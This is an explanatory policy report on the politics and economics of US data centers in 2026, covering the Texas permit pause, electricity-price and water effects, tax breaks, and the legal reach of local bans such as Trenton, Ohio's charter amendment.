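
| Subject | Rove's description | What the order told regulators to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A plan for water use | Expected annual and peak use, sources and cooling technology |
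| Power | A plan for power use and sharing capacity | Expected annual and peak use, on-site generation and other ways to reduce demand on the grid |
| Site | Local agreement | Steps to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors |
| Taxes | Property tax paid without incentives | All state and local tax breaks and other public aid, received or expected |
| Ownership | Not mentioned | Who owns and controls the project |

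A developer could answer all of these questions while taking every available tax break and building where the neighbors didn't want a data center. Abbott had made tougher demands in June. He told the state utility commission to make data centers pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need and to ensure that connecting them would lower residential bills. He also urged the legislature to require cooling systems that reuse water and to end the sales-tax exemption, according to The Real Deal (2026). The exemption would stay in force until lawmakers acted, and in late July state officials expected at least 10 more data centers to qualify for it each month through the end of the year.

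Requiring local agreement would probably take new legislation too. The Texas Tribune found that more than half of the data centers planned in Texas are in places governed only by a county. Counties there usually have little power to block development.

Within two weeks of the order, at least 43 companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, had publicly supported the audit, even though it froze their own grid connections. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said the review could "showcase the good actors". Developers had asked to connect more than 474 gigawatts of new demand, over five times the Texas grid's record peak, and much of that will probably never be built. An audit that weeds out speculative projects would help serious developers, and it could also spare other customers the cost of power lines to data centers that never open. Gina Hinojosa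 said that if the regulated companies were cheering, the rules must have been written for them, but that doesn't quite follow, because other customers could benefit too.

But the companies' support doesn't confirm Rove's claim either. They had agreed to answer questions, which is much easier than giving up a tax break or letting a town reject a data center.

### How the Texas suspension ended

The grid operator, ERCOT, had already planned to examine several of the projects, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026). The order did not cover many others, including data centers with their own power plants, according to *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026).

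Abbott partly closed that gap on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until they had completed audits by ERCOT and the state water planning board. He said the agency would need information from the audits to judge future applications, Cobler reported in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026). In October, two advocacy groups found that some construction permits had still gone through an automated filing system. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and switched to paper applications.

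On November 13, ten days after Abbott lost, his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information. By November 16 the agency was issuing permits again, as Mesa reported in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (2026). One of the first permits went to a gas power plant that would serve a $24 billion data center SpaceX has proposed in the Rio Grande Valley. The plant would have a capacity of about 750 MW, enough for more than 600,000 homes.

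Hinojosa's campaign had called the pause a "scam", and its prediction of November 4 was off by only nine days. Other critics had dismissed the pause as "political theater", the San Antonio Current reported in August. ERCOT had answers from 433 of the 465 large power users it had asked, so a defender of Abbott could say that the pause had done its job. But ERCOT did not plan to publish its findings until December 10, and regulators were not going to discuss them until a week later. Abbott had said the agency needed the audit to make good decisions, yet he let it resume before the results were out. That gives Hinojosa's suspicion a solid basis, although it doesn't prove what Abbott intended in August.

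Hinojosa's own record is mixed. She voted for data center tax incentives in 2017, her first year in the legislature, according to The Daily Signal's *Texas Governor’s Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*. The article also reports a promise from Abbott's side that he would write his standards into law, but he lost, so that promise remains untested.

Still, the suspension got companies to answer questions, which an earlier survey had mostly failed to do. Earlier in 2026, the utility commission notified 377 companies of a survey about water and power use, and 28 responded, or 7 percent. ERCOT's audit, which covered projects waiting to connect to the grid, got answers from 93 percent. The two groups differ, but the waiting projects had a strong reason to reply because Texas could refuse them a connection. Conditions seem to work while developers still need something from the government.

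### Pledges and contracts

Some companies offered to meet the most popular condition without a governor's order. In January, Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set its electricity rates high enough to cover the new power plants, transmission lines and grid upgrades its AI data centers require. OpenAI made a similar promise a week later, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026).

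OpenAI's *Stargate Community* describes how two data center sites would get their power. In Milam County, Texas, its partner SB Energy plans to pay for new generation and storage that would supply most of the campus's power. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy will use its existing resources and a battery system that the project pays for. OpenAI says the Michigan arrangement is designed to help protect other customers' supply and rates, but it doesn't guarantee this. Whether those customers are protected depends on how much spare power DTE has.

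Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and two other Democrats asked the companies for details. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) said in January that the answers did not explain how the companies, rather than consumers, would bear the full cost. In a further report in October, Warren found that major technology companies were still not covering all their infrastructure costs, and that companies continued to seek billions in tax breaks and use nondisclosure agreements.

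A company can drop a voluntary pledge when it becomes expensive. Microsoft's is harder to drop than most because it would result in a rate that regulators approve, and Microsoft would have to pay that rate to get electricity. But regulators still have to agree to the rate and correctly estimate which costs the data center causes.

Community benefit agreements are meant to do the same for local promises. A developer signs a contract with a town or residents' groups, offering things like payments, local hiring or noise limits in return for their support. A promise to "try" to hire locally is worth little, and residents need to know who can sue if the developer breaks the agreement and whether it binds later owners of the site. The bond requirement in Perry, Ohio, deals with part of this problem. A town has much less to bargain with once it has approved a project, so residents who learn the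 developer's name only after the vote have missed their best chance to negotiate.

### Lower bills without losing the investment

Democrats who campaigned against data centers now have to decide what to do about them. In *Voters want relief from rising power bills*, Gioino (2026) says they need to answer voters' complaints without stifling an industry that drives growth. The party also has close ties to construction unions, and Democrats control the governorship and legislature in Virginia, the state with the most data centers.

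Many of the winning Democrats have settled on similar terms, according to *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026). Companies would supply their own power and pay for the infrastructure they need. They would also lose their tax breaks, stop using nondisclosure agreements and accept environmental and labor protections. Hinojosa's similar plan for Texas would require developers to use licensed union labor and show that households won't pay more for power or water. It would also give communities a say in where data centers go. Brookings' advice to use any pause to gather data and open up the process is consistent with these terms.

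These terms are stronger than Abbott's August order because most of them would become law, but bills that the Texas legislature passes in the spring of 2027 generally won't take effect until September 1. Ending the sales-tax exemption looks most likely to pass, since 23 state senators back it, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee. In the meantime, Hinojosa can replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs the utility and environmental commissions.

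Competition between states is a harder problem. Rove praised Abbott's conditions but predicted that the friendliest states would win the investment. If he's right, a state that asks for a lot may lose projects to one that asks for little, so each has a reason to weaken its terms. A national standard would remove that pressure, but Rove expected no action from Washington for two years. States with plentiful power or good sites can probably ask for more, because developers have fewer alternatives to them.

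### How the industry responded to the vote

On November 5, two days after the election, OpenAI announced commitments to the places where it builds, along with policy proposals. Its *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* says that host communities should have a clear say. Curi reported that the company outlined tens of millions of dollars for free school lunches, parks, first responders and other local needs.

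OpenAI also began calling data centers "compute campuses". The brand strategist Allen Adamson explained the appeal to Fortune: "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse" (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*). Some policymakers and consumer advocates thought the name was a gimmick. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that the company chose it partly to provoke a conversation, and that data centers had to become lasting, "economically transformative" projects for the places that host them.

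Much of this shift began before the election. In late October, the companies were promising to take fewer subsidies, keep fewer secrets or pay host communities more, according to ABC News' *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026). The election gave them a stronger reason to keep these promises, and it brought in officials who want binding rules.

Amazon has set aside $1 billion over five years for communities with data centers. That would make a difference to a small town's budget, but $200 million a year is a small expense for the industry. Even if Amazon accounted for only a tenth of the $700 billion that it and four other companies expected to spend in 2026, the fund would add about 0.3 percent to its spending. Companies could afford to offer much more if the alternative were losing the site.

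Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, has said since the election that she doesn't hate data centers, only the way they take advantage of the state. But analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expect outgoing Governor Abbott's late burst of permits to harden Democrats' demands that she take a firm stand, which would make an early deal with the industry less likely.

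## Do data centers raise power bills, strain water and repay their host towns?

A data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills, depending on how much it costs to supply the data center with power and who pays.

### Two ways to change a bill

A utility pays for its power plants and lines whether customers use a lot of electricity or a little, and it recovers those fixed costs through its rates. Suppose a utility has $1 billion of fixed costs a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so each kWh must bring in 10 cents. Then a data center opens and uses 2 billion kWh a year, a constant draw of about 230 MW. If supplying it adds $100 million a year to the fixed costs, the utility spreads $1.1 billion over 12 billion kWh. The rate falls to 9.2 cents, and an average home saves almost $90 a year. If supplying it adds $400 million, the rate rises to 11.7 cents and the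 same home pays about $175 more. The rate stays at 10 cents if the added cost is $200 million, or 10 cents for each new kWh.

This assumes the data center pays the same rate as everyone else, but large customers often negotiate a discount. If the data center adds $200 million of costs and pays only 6 cents per kWh, it contributes $120 million. Other customers cover the remaining $80 million, which raises their rate to 10.8 cents.

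Data centers can also raise the market price of power. In much of the country, utilities buy electricity in a wholesale market, where every power plant gets the price of the most expensive one needed. Say customers are buying 100 units at $50 each. A data center needs five more, and the next power plant charges $60 per unit. All 105 units now cost $60 each, so the original customers pay $1,000 more, even though the data center pays in full for its own five.

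### Prices through 2024

The best-known evidence that growth in electricity demand can lower prices comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, which compared electricity use and retail prices across the states from 2019 to 2024. Inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose where it shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. Other things being equal, a 10 percent increase in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower.

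That result covers all growth in demand, including from new factories. It is also a correlation, and companies like to build where power is cheap, so low prices may have attracted the demand. Wiser (2025), from the same laboratory, warned in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* that the effect "could go either way".

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centers lowered residential electricity rates by about 6 percent from 2019 to 2024 for the average customer, whose state's data center capacity grew by 160 percent. To separate cause from correlation, the researchers looked for something that influences where data centers go but has no other connection to electricity prices. They chose the miles of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state, because fiber-optic cables often follow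 highways and the plan was drawn up without regard to power prices decades later. They used those miles to predict data center growth in each state, then checked how prices moved where predicted growth was high.

The highway plan may be linked to power rates in ways that don't involve data centers. States with more planned highway could also have more warehouses and factories, or cheaper land for power lines, and any of these might affect rates. The researchers control for population and economic output, but that only partly solves the problem. The plan is also a fairly weak predictor of data centers (its F-statistic is 7.8, and economists usually want at least 10), though a test designed for weak predictors still rules out a price increase. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, which have an interest in selling more power.

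Studies of smaller areas are less favorable to data centers, but the effects they find are small. A Georgia Tech working paper found that after a county's first data center arrived, residential electricity rates rose by 3.6 percent in the counties where the comparison was cleanest. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consulting firm E3, notes that the paper covers only some US counties and that today's much larger clusters of data centers could have different effects.

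In New Jersey, Rutgers University researchers compared ZIP codes and called the evidence of large local increases in power bills "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude" (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). Comparing ZIP codes can miss an increase because regulators usually set one residential rate for a utility's whole territory. If a data center adds $5 a month to every customer's bill, the homes next door and the homes 50 miles away show the same increase. The researchers also looked for higher bills among other customers of the same utility and didn't find them.

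Average residential electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 but rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026). In Virginia and Texas, two of the biggest data center states, real prices had been falling but then rose.

Data centers were only one possible reason for rising power prices. Utilities were also replacing old equipment, repairing storm damage and paying more for natural gas. In California, wildfire costs alone add roughly 4 cents per kWh. *Drivers of Electricity Prices and Load Growth in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Arent and Sandalow, 2026) reports that experts at a series of Columbia University roundtables concluded that large new users had not been a principal driver of price increases. Google's charitable arm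 supported both Columbia papers.

### The mid-Atlantic auctions

The strongest evidence that data centers have already raised costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, DC, and 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio and New Jersey. Besides its electricity market, PJM has a capacity market, which pays power plants to promise that they will be available when demand peaks. PJM sets the capacity price in an auction, usually well before the year it covers. For the year that began in June 2024, the price was $28.92 per MW per day. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, shows that the price has been at least nine times as high ever since.

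PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculates what each auction would have cost without data centers in the demand forecast. Utility Dive (2026) reported that the firm attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total cost of four auctions to data centers.

| Year beginning in June | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Cost due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
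| 2025 | $270 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026 | $329 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $333 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $325 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, negotiated a price cap that limited what the later auctions could cost, so the falling share doesn't mean that data centers now put less pressure on the grid. Without the cap, the price for the year beginning in 2027 would have been almost $530, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, and much of the difference would have counted as a cost of data centers.

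The cost per unit of electricity is a more useful figure for a household. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the total wholesale cost of power in PJM at $116.53 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh) from January through July 2026. Data centers added $10.48 of that through the capacity market. If suppliers passed on that $10.48 in proportion to use, a home using 10,500 kWh a year would pay about $110 more a year, or $9 a month.

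That increase explains less than a third of the $37 rise in wholesale costs from $79.57 a year earlier. About $24 of the rise came from the price of electricity itself. Fuel cost more, and a severe winter storm in January strained the grid. The monitor also blames the way PJM applies penalty prices when power lines reach their limits. Data centers probably added to some of these costs too, but the $10.48 doesn't include that contribution.

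However, the auction totals overstate what customers pay. As Power Magazine explains, some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, so they don't buy all their capacity at the auction price.

About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion data center cost in the auction for 2027 was for unbuilt data centers that developers might finish in time, Utility Dive reported. Forecasts like these can be badly wrong. PJM had planned to buy an extra 6,800 MW of supply as a backstop for data centers, but after utilities cut their forecasts, it might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Later in November, the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast, warning that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily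 (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

High capacity prices are supposed to encourage companies to build power plants, which should eventually bring prices down. So far the response has been small. Only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity won a place in the auction for 2028, while forecast peak demand had risen by about 2,000 MW since the previous auction. Lahvis and colleagues blame obstacles outside the market for much of the delay. If those obstacles remain, customers will keep paying high prices without getting much more supply.

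### What Texas could face by 2030

Texas has no capacity market, but a shortage of power there still raises the price of electricity. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of completing 371 announced Texas projects by 2030. Together the projects would draw 38.9 gigawatts, almost all of it around the clock. The researchers used their model to find the cheapest mix of new power plants, batteries and power lines, then traced the costs to household bills for May through October.

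In the main case, households pay 1.64 cents more per kWh. A home that uses 1,500 kWh in a hot month would pay about $25 extra. About two thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices, and the rest from charges for new transmission lines. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh depending on which year's weather is used.

Companies have promised to pay for their own grid connections, but even if data centers paid for every new transmission line in the model, households would still face most of the increase. Building gas plants next to the data centers would reduce the increase more, to 0.92 cents, though people living nearby would also have to put up with a power plant.

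The model is probably a poor guide to what any one town's refusal would save. The wholesale part of the increase is still 0.67 cents with only a quarter of the announced projects, compared with 1.12 cents with all of them. Location also matters a great deal. Without new power plants or lines, adding 5 gigawatts of data centers near Houston would leave a small amount of demand unmet over the season. Adding the same amount at Childress, a small town near the Panhandle, would leave more than 500 times as much unmet, because the lines there can't carry the power.

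### How these findings fit together

The findings of lower rates through 2024 and higher costs in PJM can both be right. PJM's expensive auctions began to affect customers in June 2025, five months after the data used by Lawrence Berkeley and by Watten and colleagues end. The AI building boom was still young then, and many grids had power to spare, as Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates* points out. A data center that uses spare capacity is like the $100 million case in the example above, while one that arrives during a shortage is more like the $400 million case.

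Comparing states also hides some of the harm. When data centers in Virginia push up PJM's capacity price, customers in Delaware and West Virginia pay more too. A study that compares Virginia with those two states can therefore find that Virginia's rates rose no faster, even if data centers raised rates in all three. E3 notes that the laboratory's finding linking growth to lower prices did not hold in the PJM region.

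Some of the most alarming figures don't measure household bills. Gioino cites a Bloomberg analysis in which wholesale prices near some data centers rose as much as 267 percent in five years. That is the largest increase at particular points on the grid, and wholesale power is only part of a bill. The comparison probably also starts in 2020, when the pandemic had made power unusually cheap.

Data centers probably didn't raise most people's power bills much before 2025, and may have lowered them. Since then they have raised costs in the mid-Atlantic, and they are likely to do the same wherever demand grows faster than utilities can build. A town deciding on a project needs to know how much spare power its own grid has, which a national average doesn't show.

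### Making data centers pay their own costs

Regulators can keep some of these costs from reaching households by charging large users a separate rate. In the opening example, the data center would pay all $400 million of the costs it adds, or 20 cents per kWh, and everyone else would still pay 10 cents.

These rates also protect customers if a data center closes or never opens. If the utility in the example spent the extra $400 million a year and the data center then left, the remaining customers would have to pay 14 cents per kWh. A special rate can require a long contract, a minimum monthly payment, a deposit and a fee for leaving early. In 2025, Ohio regulators approved one for AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area. For up to 12 years, large new data centers there must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. AEP Ohio says requests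 for new service fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. Many developers had apparently been asking for power they weren't sure they would need.

Other states are taking similar steps. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that Oregon passed a law requiring utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries, and that Delaware paused connections above 25 MW while it worked on a rate.

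It is hard to decide which costs a data center causes. The cost of a substation at its gate is easy to assign, but a new transmission line 100 miles away might serve the data center, replace an aging line and make the whole region's supply more reliable, so a utility can present it as a benefit to everyone. One analysis that Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite found that customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects to connect data centers. Another found that a typical 100 MW data center in parts of four states paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. Cornell researchers, by contrast, estimate that data centers pay only about 38 percent of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth, according to Gioino. These findings differ partly because they cover different places, and probably also because researchers made different choices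 about which distant lines and power plants to count.

Disputes over power rates can continue after regulators approve them, as they have in Georgia. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center expansion in Georgia has implications for consumers’ power bills* (2026), the consumer advocate Patty Durand writes that households and small businesses began paying some of the costs of gas plants for data centers on June 1. Durand campaigns for lower rates, so this is one side's account, but it helps explain why control of the state's Public Service Commission was contested.

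Even a perfect special rate would not stop data centers from raising the price that everyone pays in the PJM auctions. To prevent that, data centers have to bring new supply or use less when power is short. A grid needs enough plants for its few most demanding hours, so a data center that shuts down or switches to its own generators during those hours may not require any new plants. PJM said in January 2026 that it would offer faster connections to data centers that pay for new generation. Those that can't add supply might have to accept power cuts during emergencies. Diesel backup generators create a different local problem.

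### Water

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Many data centers get rid of it by evaporating water, and each gallon carries away about 2.5 kWh of heat. A 100 MW data center produces 2.4 million kWh of heat a day, so if it relied entirely on evaporation it would use almost a million gallons a day, about as much as 12,000 people use at home.

Some data centers need very little new water because they circulate the same water through sealed pipes and cool it with fans and chillers, much as a car cools its engine. These systems usually use more electricity. Virginia's legislative research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, reported in 2024 that most data centers in the state used no more water than a large office building, while a few used far more.

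Power plants use water too. A gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 0.2 gallons per kWh, or about 480,000 gallons a day for a 100 MW data center. Coal and nuclear plants typically use more than twice as much, while wind turbines and solar panels use almost none. If sealed cooling raised the data center's electricity use by 10 percent, a gas plant would need another 48,000 gallons a day, far less than the data center could save by giving up evaporative cooling. A requirement to reuse cooling water, like those that Greg Abbott and James Talarico proposed in Texas, therefore makes sense in most dry places.

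Nationally, data centers use little water for cooling. Lawrence Berkeley's 2024 report on data center energy use estimated the total at about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly what 570,000 people use at home, with another 211 billion gallons linked to the electricity supply. But water is expensive to move, so a national total is a poor guide to whether a particular town has enough. A large city beside one of the Great Lakes could easily supply a data center with a million gallons a day, but that is about as much as all the homes in a town of 12,000 people use.

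A data center's peak daily water use matters more than its yearly total. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when lawns and crops also need water and rivers may be low. A town might have enough water for the year but lack the pumps, pipes or treatment plant to meet demand in August. Before approving a project, officials need to know its highest daily use, where the water will come from and what happens in a drought.

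In the desert, data centers often compete with farms for water. A million gallons a day for a year would irrigate about 220 acres of pecans, assuming the trees need five feet of water a year. If a data center bought the rights to that water and the farm stopped irrigating, total water use in the area would stay the same, but there would be about 220 fewer acres of orchard. Farmers near Project Jupiter in New Mexico therefore have reason to worry about losing water to a richer buyer, even if the data center's use is small compared with agriculture's.

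### Jobs

A data center employs many more people during construction than after it opens. Virginia's legislative research agency found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employed about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors. Construction could involve about 1,500 workers at its peak. A campus with several such buildings might have a few hundred permanent jobs, and building it in stages could keep construction crews busy for years.

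The host town therefore gets a busy period for its motels and restaurants, then fairly few permanent jobs. In a town as small as Harwood, North Dakota, 1,500 construction workers would outnumber the residents, so most would have to come from elsewhere.

Fifty permanent jobs are worth having if the alternative is an empty field or an abandoned mill. In Jay, Maine, a data center could replace some of the jobs lost with the paper mill. A data center is less attractive where another employer wants the land. A factory on the old General Motors site in Janesville, Wisconsin, might employ many more people, but the town would have to find a company willing to build one. Counts of data center jobs don't show what would have happened to the site otherwise.

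### Property taxes and tax breaks

Property tax is often the best reason for a town to want a data center. A data center can be worth billions of dollars and adds no students to the local schools. In five Virginia localities with established data center industries, data centers provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue, according to the state's legislative research agency.

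Virginia's results don't apply to every state, partly because its counties can tax the computers as well as the building. In an AI data center, the computers may be worth more than everything else combined. Ohio stopped taxing most business equipment years ago, so an Ohio town mainly gets tax on the land and buildings. Suppose a $1 billion data center contains $600 million of equipment and the tax rate is 1 percent. A county that taxes everything collects $10 million a year, and one that exempts the equipment collects $4 million. If the second county also forgives three quarters of the remaining tax to attract the developer, it collects $1 million. This may be one reason it has been harder to win support for data centers in Ohio, though its cities can collect income tax from the workers.

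Tax revenue from equipment is less dependable than tax revenue from land. Computers lose value quickly, so unless the company keeps replacing them, its tax payments can fall within a few years. Some of the gain may also go to the rest of the state, because many states give districts less school aid as their property values rise.

A town can gain from a data center's property taxes while the state loses money on the same project through a sales-tax exemption. Ruddock reported that Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, projects that the Texas exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion, or about $100 per Texan. That is close to the two-year estimate of $3.2 billion cited in the Senate race, and probably covers the same budget period. The cost can continue long after construction because companies replace their computers every few years, and Texas lets the largest data centers keep the exemption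 for 20 years.

The projection measures the tax that companies don't pay on their purchases. Whether Texas loses $3.3 billion depends on how many of the data centers would have come without the exemption. For example, if each one saves $100 million in sales tax and pays the state $40 million in other taxes, the state collects $40 million from every data center under the exemption. It would collect $140 million from each one that still came without the exemption. In this example, the exemption makes money for the state only if more than 71 percent of the data centers would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

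That seems unlikely in a place with plentiful land and power, which developers need regardless of the tax rate. It is more plausible where two states offer similar sites but only one has an exemption. But states rarely know which projects depended on the tax break, and they often underestimate how many companies will use it. Ohio's exemption cost almost 12 times the official estimate in 2025. A cap on the total would at least have limited the extra cost.

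## What the votes can stop, and how much construction is at risk

A town can usually keep a data center out if it changes its rules before officials approve the project. After that, the developer may have a right to build even if voters oppose the project.

### How far a town can go

For a century, American towns have restricted what people can build. In 1926, the US Supreme Court let Euclid, Ohio, a village near Cleveland, stop a landowner from using land for factories. Under that decision, a court will strike down a zoning rule only if it is clearly arbitrary and has no real connection to public health, safety or welfare. A rule meant to limit noise or protect a town's water supply should pass that test.

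Towns can also put land-use decisions to a vote. In 1976, the same court upheld a charter amendment in Eastlake, another Cleveland suburb, that required a citywide vote on any land-use change the council approved. The measures that passed in Grove City and Janesville are narrower versions of that requirement.

Landowners can argue that a ban takes their property without compensation, but they rarely win if the land still has some other reasonable use. For example, a farmer who loses an offer of $40,000 an acre still has a farm worth $10,000 an acre. Temporary halts are even harder to challenge this way. In 2002, the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and most data center moratoriums are much shorter.

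Some states give their towns less power to ban data centers. Pennsylvania generally requires every municipality to allow each lawful use of land somewhere within its borders, so a complete ban would probably fail in court. None of the 41 measures was in Pennsylvania.

Developers were suing over local restrictions well before the election. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes federal lawsuits accusing cities and counties of violating developers' constitutional rights with moratoriums aimed at their projects. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* describes other suits, which claim that officials exceeded their authority or denied developers equal protection. The claim that officials exceeded their authority is most promising in places like rural Texas, where counties have few powers over land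 use. The constitutional claims are harder to win against a general rule than against one written to stop a single company.

### Cities and townships in Ohio

Ohio's constitution lets cities and villages make local rules, including zoning, that don't conflict with the state's general laws. Those with charters can also set many of their own procedures, and their residents can petition to add a limit on data centers to the charter. A council can generally repeal an ordinary ordinance on its own, but it needs voters' approval to repeal a charter amendment.

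Townships have only the powers that the state legislature gives them. A township that has never adopted zoning has little control over what a landowner builds. Residents of most townships can't propose a law by petition, but a township's first zoning plan takes effect only if voters approve it, and residents can petition for a referendum on later changes. In November, Monroe and Sprigg townships used zoning to protect farmland.

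Cities and townships cannot use zoning to block a large power plant that the state has approved. A state board decides on plants of 50 MW or more, including the 150 MW gas plant proposed outside Upper Sandusky.

The Ohio Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that city residents may hold referendums on legislative decisions, such as a rezoning, but not on administrative ones, such as approving a site plan that follows existing rules. Residents who first hear of a project after the rezoning may therefore be unable to force a referendum on it.

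Data center opponents in Wilmington, Ohio, acted in time to challenge the city's rezonings. But the Ohio Supreme Court kept a separate measure to restrict data centers off the ballot, and residents said they would try again (Shakur, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*, 2026). Without a wider restriction, the council could consider a data center on other land, although residents could try to force another referendum.

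### Projects that already have permits

Trenton, Ohio, is the main test so far of whether a November measure can stop an approved project. The developer Prologis is building a 250 MW campus there, reportedly for Amazon's cloud business. The campus's capacity is ten times the limit that voters put in the city charter. Two days after the vote, it was still unclear whether the limit applied to the project (Shakur, 2026, *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger*).

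Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in the industrial district. The city issued Prologis a zoning certificate that December and kept granting permits in 2026 while a neighbor was appealing the site plan. The neighbor lost the appeal in June. On November 9, lawyers for residents demanded that the city revoke the certificate, and Prologis sued the city three days later (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*).

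In its federal lawsuit, Prologis argues that it has a "vested" right to finish because it received valid permits and has spent more than $42 million. It also argues that the amendment is unconstitutional. Lawyers for Trenton taxpayers disagree, according to *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (Nissley, 2026). *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026) reported that construction was continuing in mid-November.

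Ohio law favors developers in this kind of dispute. Under a 1960 state supreme court decision, someone whose building permit application complies with current zoning is generally entitled to the permit, even if the city changes the zoning afterward. Many other states protect a developer only after it has obtained a permit and spent a lot of money relying on it, and Prologis says it has done both. The residents would probably do better to look for a flaw in the original approvals, or for buildings that still need permits, than to argue that the vote canceled everything.

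The city says it will defend the lawsuit. But on November 19, a group of residents asked to join the case because they thought the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal", according to Nissley (2026), in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*. Their worry is understandable, because the city also approved the project. It could settle by letting Prologis finish, and the residents would be better placed to object as parties to the case. Even if Prologis wins on its permits, the amendment could block the next large data center in Trenton.

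Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, had a similar problem without a ballot measure. The city adopted new zoning rules for data centers in October, but a developer had already submitted plans for a nearly seven-acre site. On November 12, the planning commission approved the plans 5–0 under the old rules, despite residents' opposition. Giella reports that the developer was trying to meet as many of the new requirements as it could. The project still needs state approval of its sewer and stormwater plans before it can get building permits.

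### How a state or Congress could override a ban

A state legislature can usually override a town. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas. The following May, the legislature passed a law that took most control over drilling away from cities, and Denton repealed its ban in June. In 2015, Ohio's supreme court likewise ruled that a city couldn't use its own permit rules to stop an oil and gas well the state had approved.

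A 2025 West Virginia law keeps counties and cities from enforcing zoning, noise and similar rules against large data centers that the state certifies. South Dakota's legislature chose to protect local bans instead.

To override Trenton's amendment, Ohio's legislature would have to pass a general law that applied across the state. Republicans kept control of both chambers, but Amy Acton, the incoming Democratic governor, could veto such a law, and overriding her veto would take three fifths of each chamber. Republican legislators would also have to justify overruling towns that voted four to one for limits. Such a law is possible but doesn't look likely soon. The challenges reported in the weeks after the election were in court.

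Congress could override towns too, as it has partly done for cell phone towers. A 1996 federal law lets local governments decide where the towers go, but they can't shut out wireless service altogether or reject a tower over the environmental effects of its radio waves if those meet federal standards. A similar law for data centers could let towns regulate noise and location but not ban the buildings. Democrats will control both houses from January, and many of them campaigned for stricter rules, so such a law has little chance of passing in the next Congress.

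### What a governor can halt alone

Governors have shown more power than other officials to restrict data centers statewide, according to The Information's *Candidates Backing Data Center Pauses Could Win*. Much of that power comes from permits. A large data center may need state approval for its generators, wastewater or use of public land, and if state agencies stop issuing a permit that a project still needs, the developer has to wait.

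Oregon first froze data center projects on state land, and on October 9 it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). Greg Abbott's halt in Texas also began with one type of approval and then expanded.

Developers have been building their own gas plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection. But a gas plant needs an air permit, often from an agency under the governor, as Thomas (2026) points out in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. A developer that avoids the grid may therefore depend more on the governor.

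A governor can't do everything this way. Repealing a tax exemption normally takes the legislature, though Ohio's governor stopped new applications because officials there award the tax break project by project. A permanent statewide ban would need a new law or, in some states, a popular vote. If a statute requires an agency to decide on permits within a fixed time, an applicant can ask a court to enforce the deadline, so an open-ended halt is riskier than one with a clear purpose and an end date.

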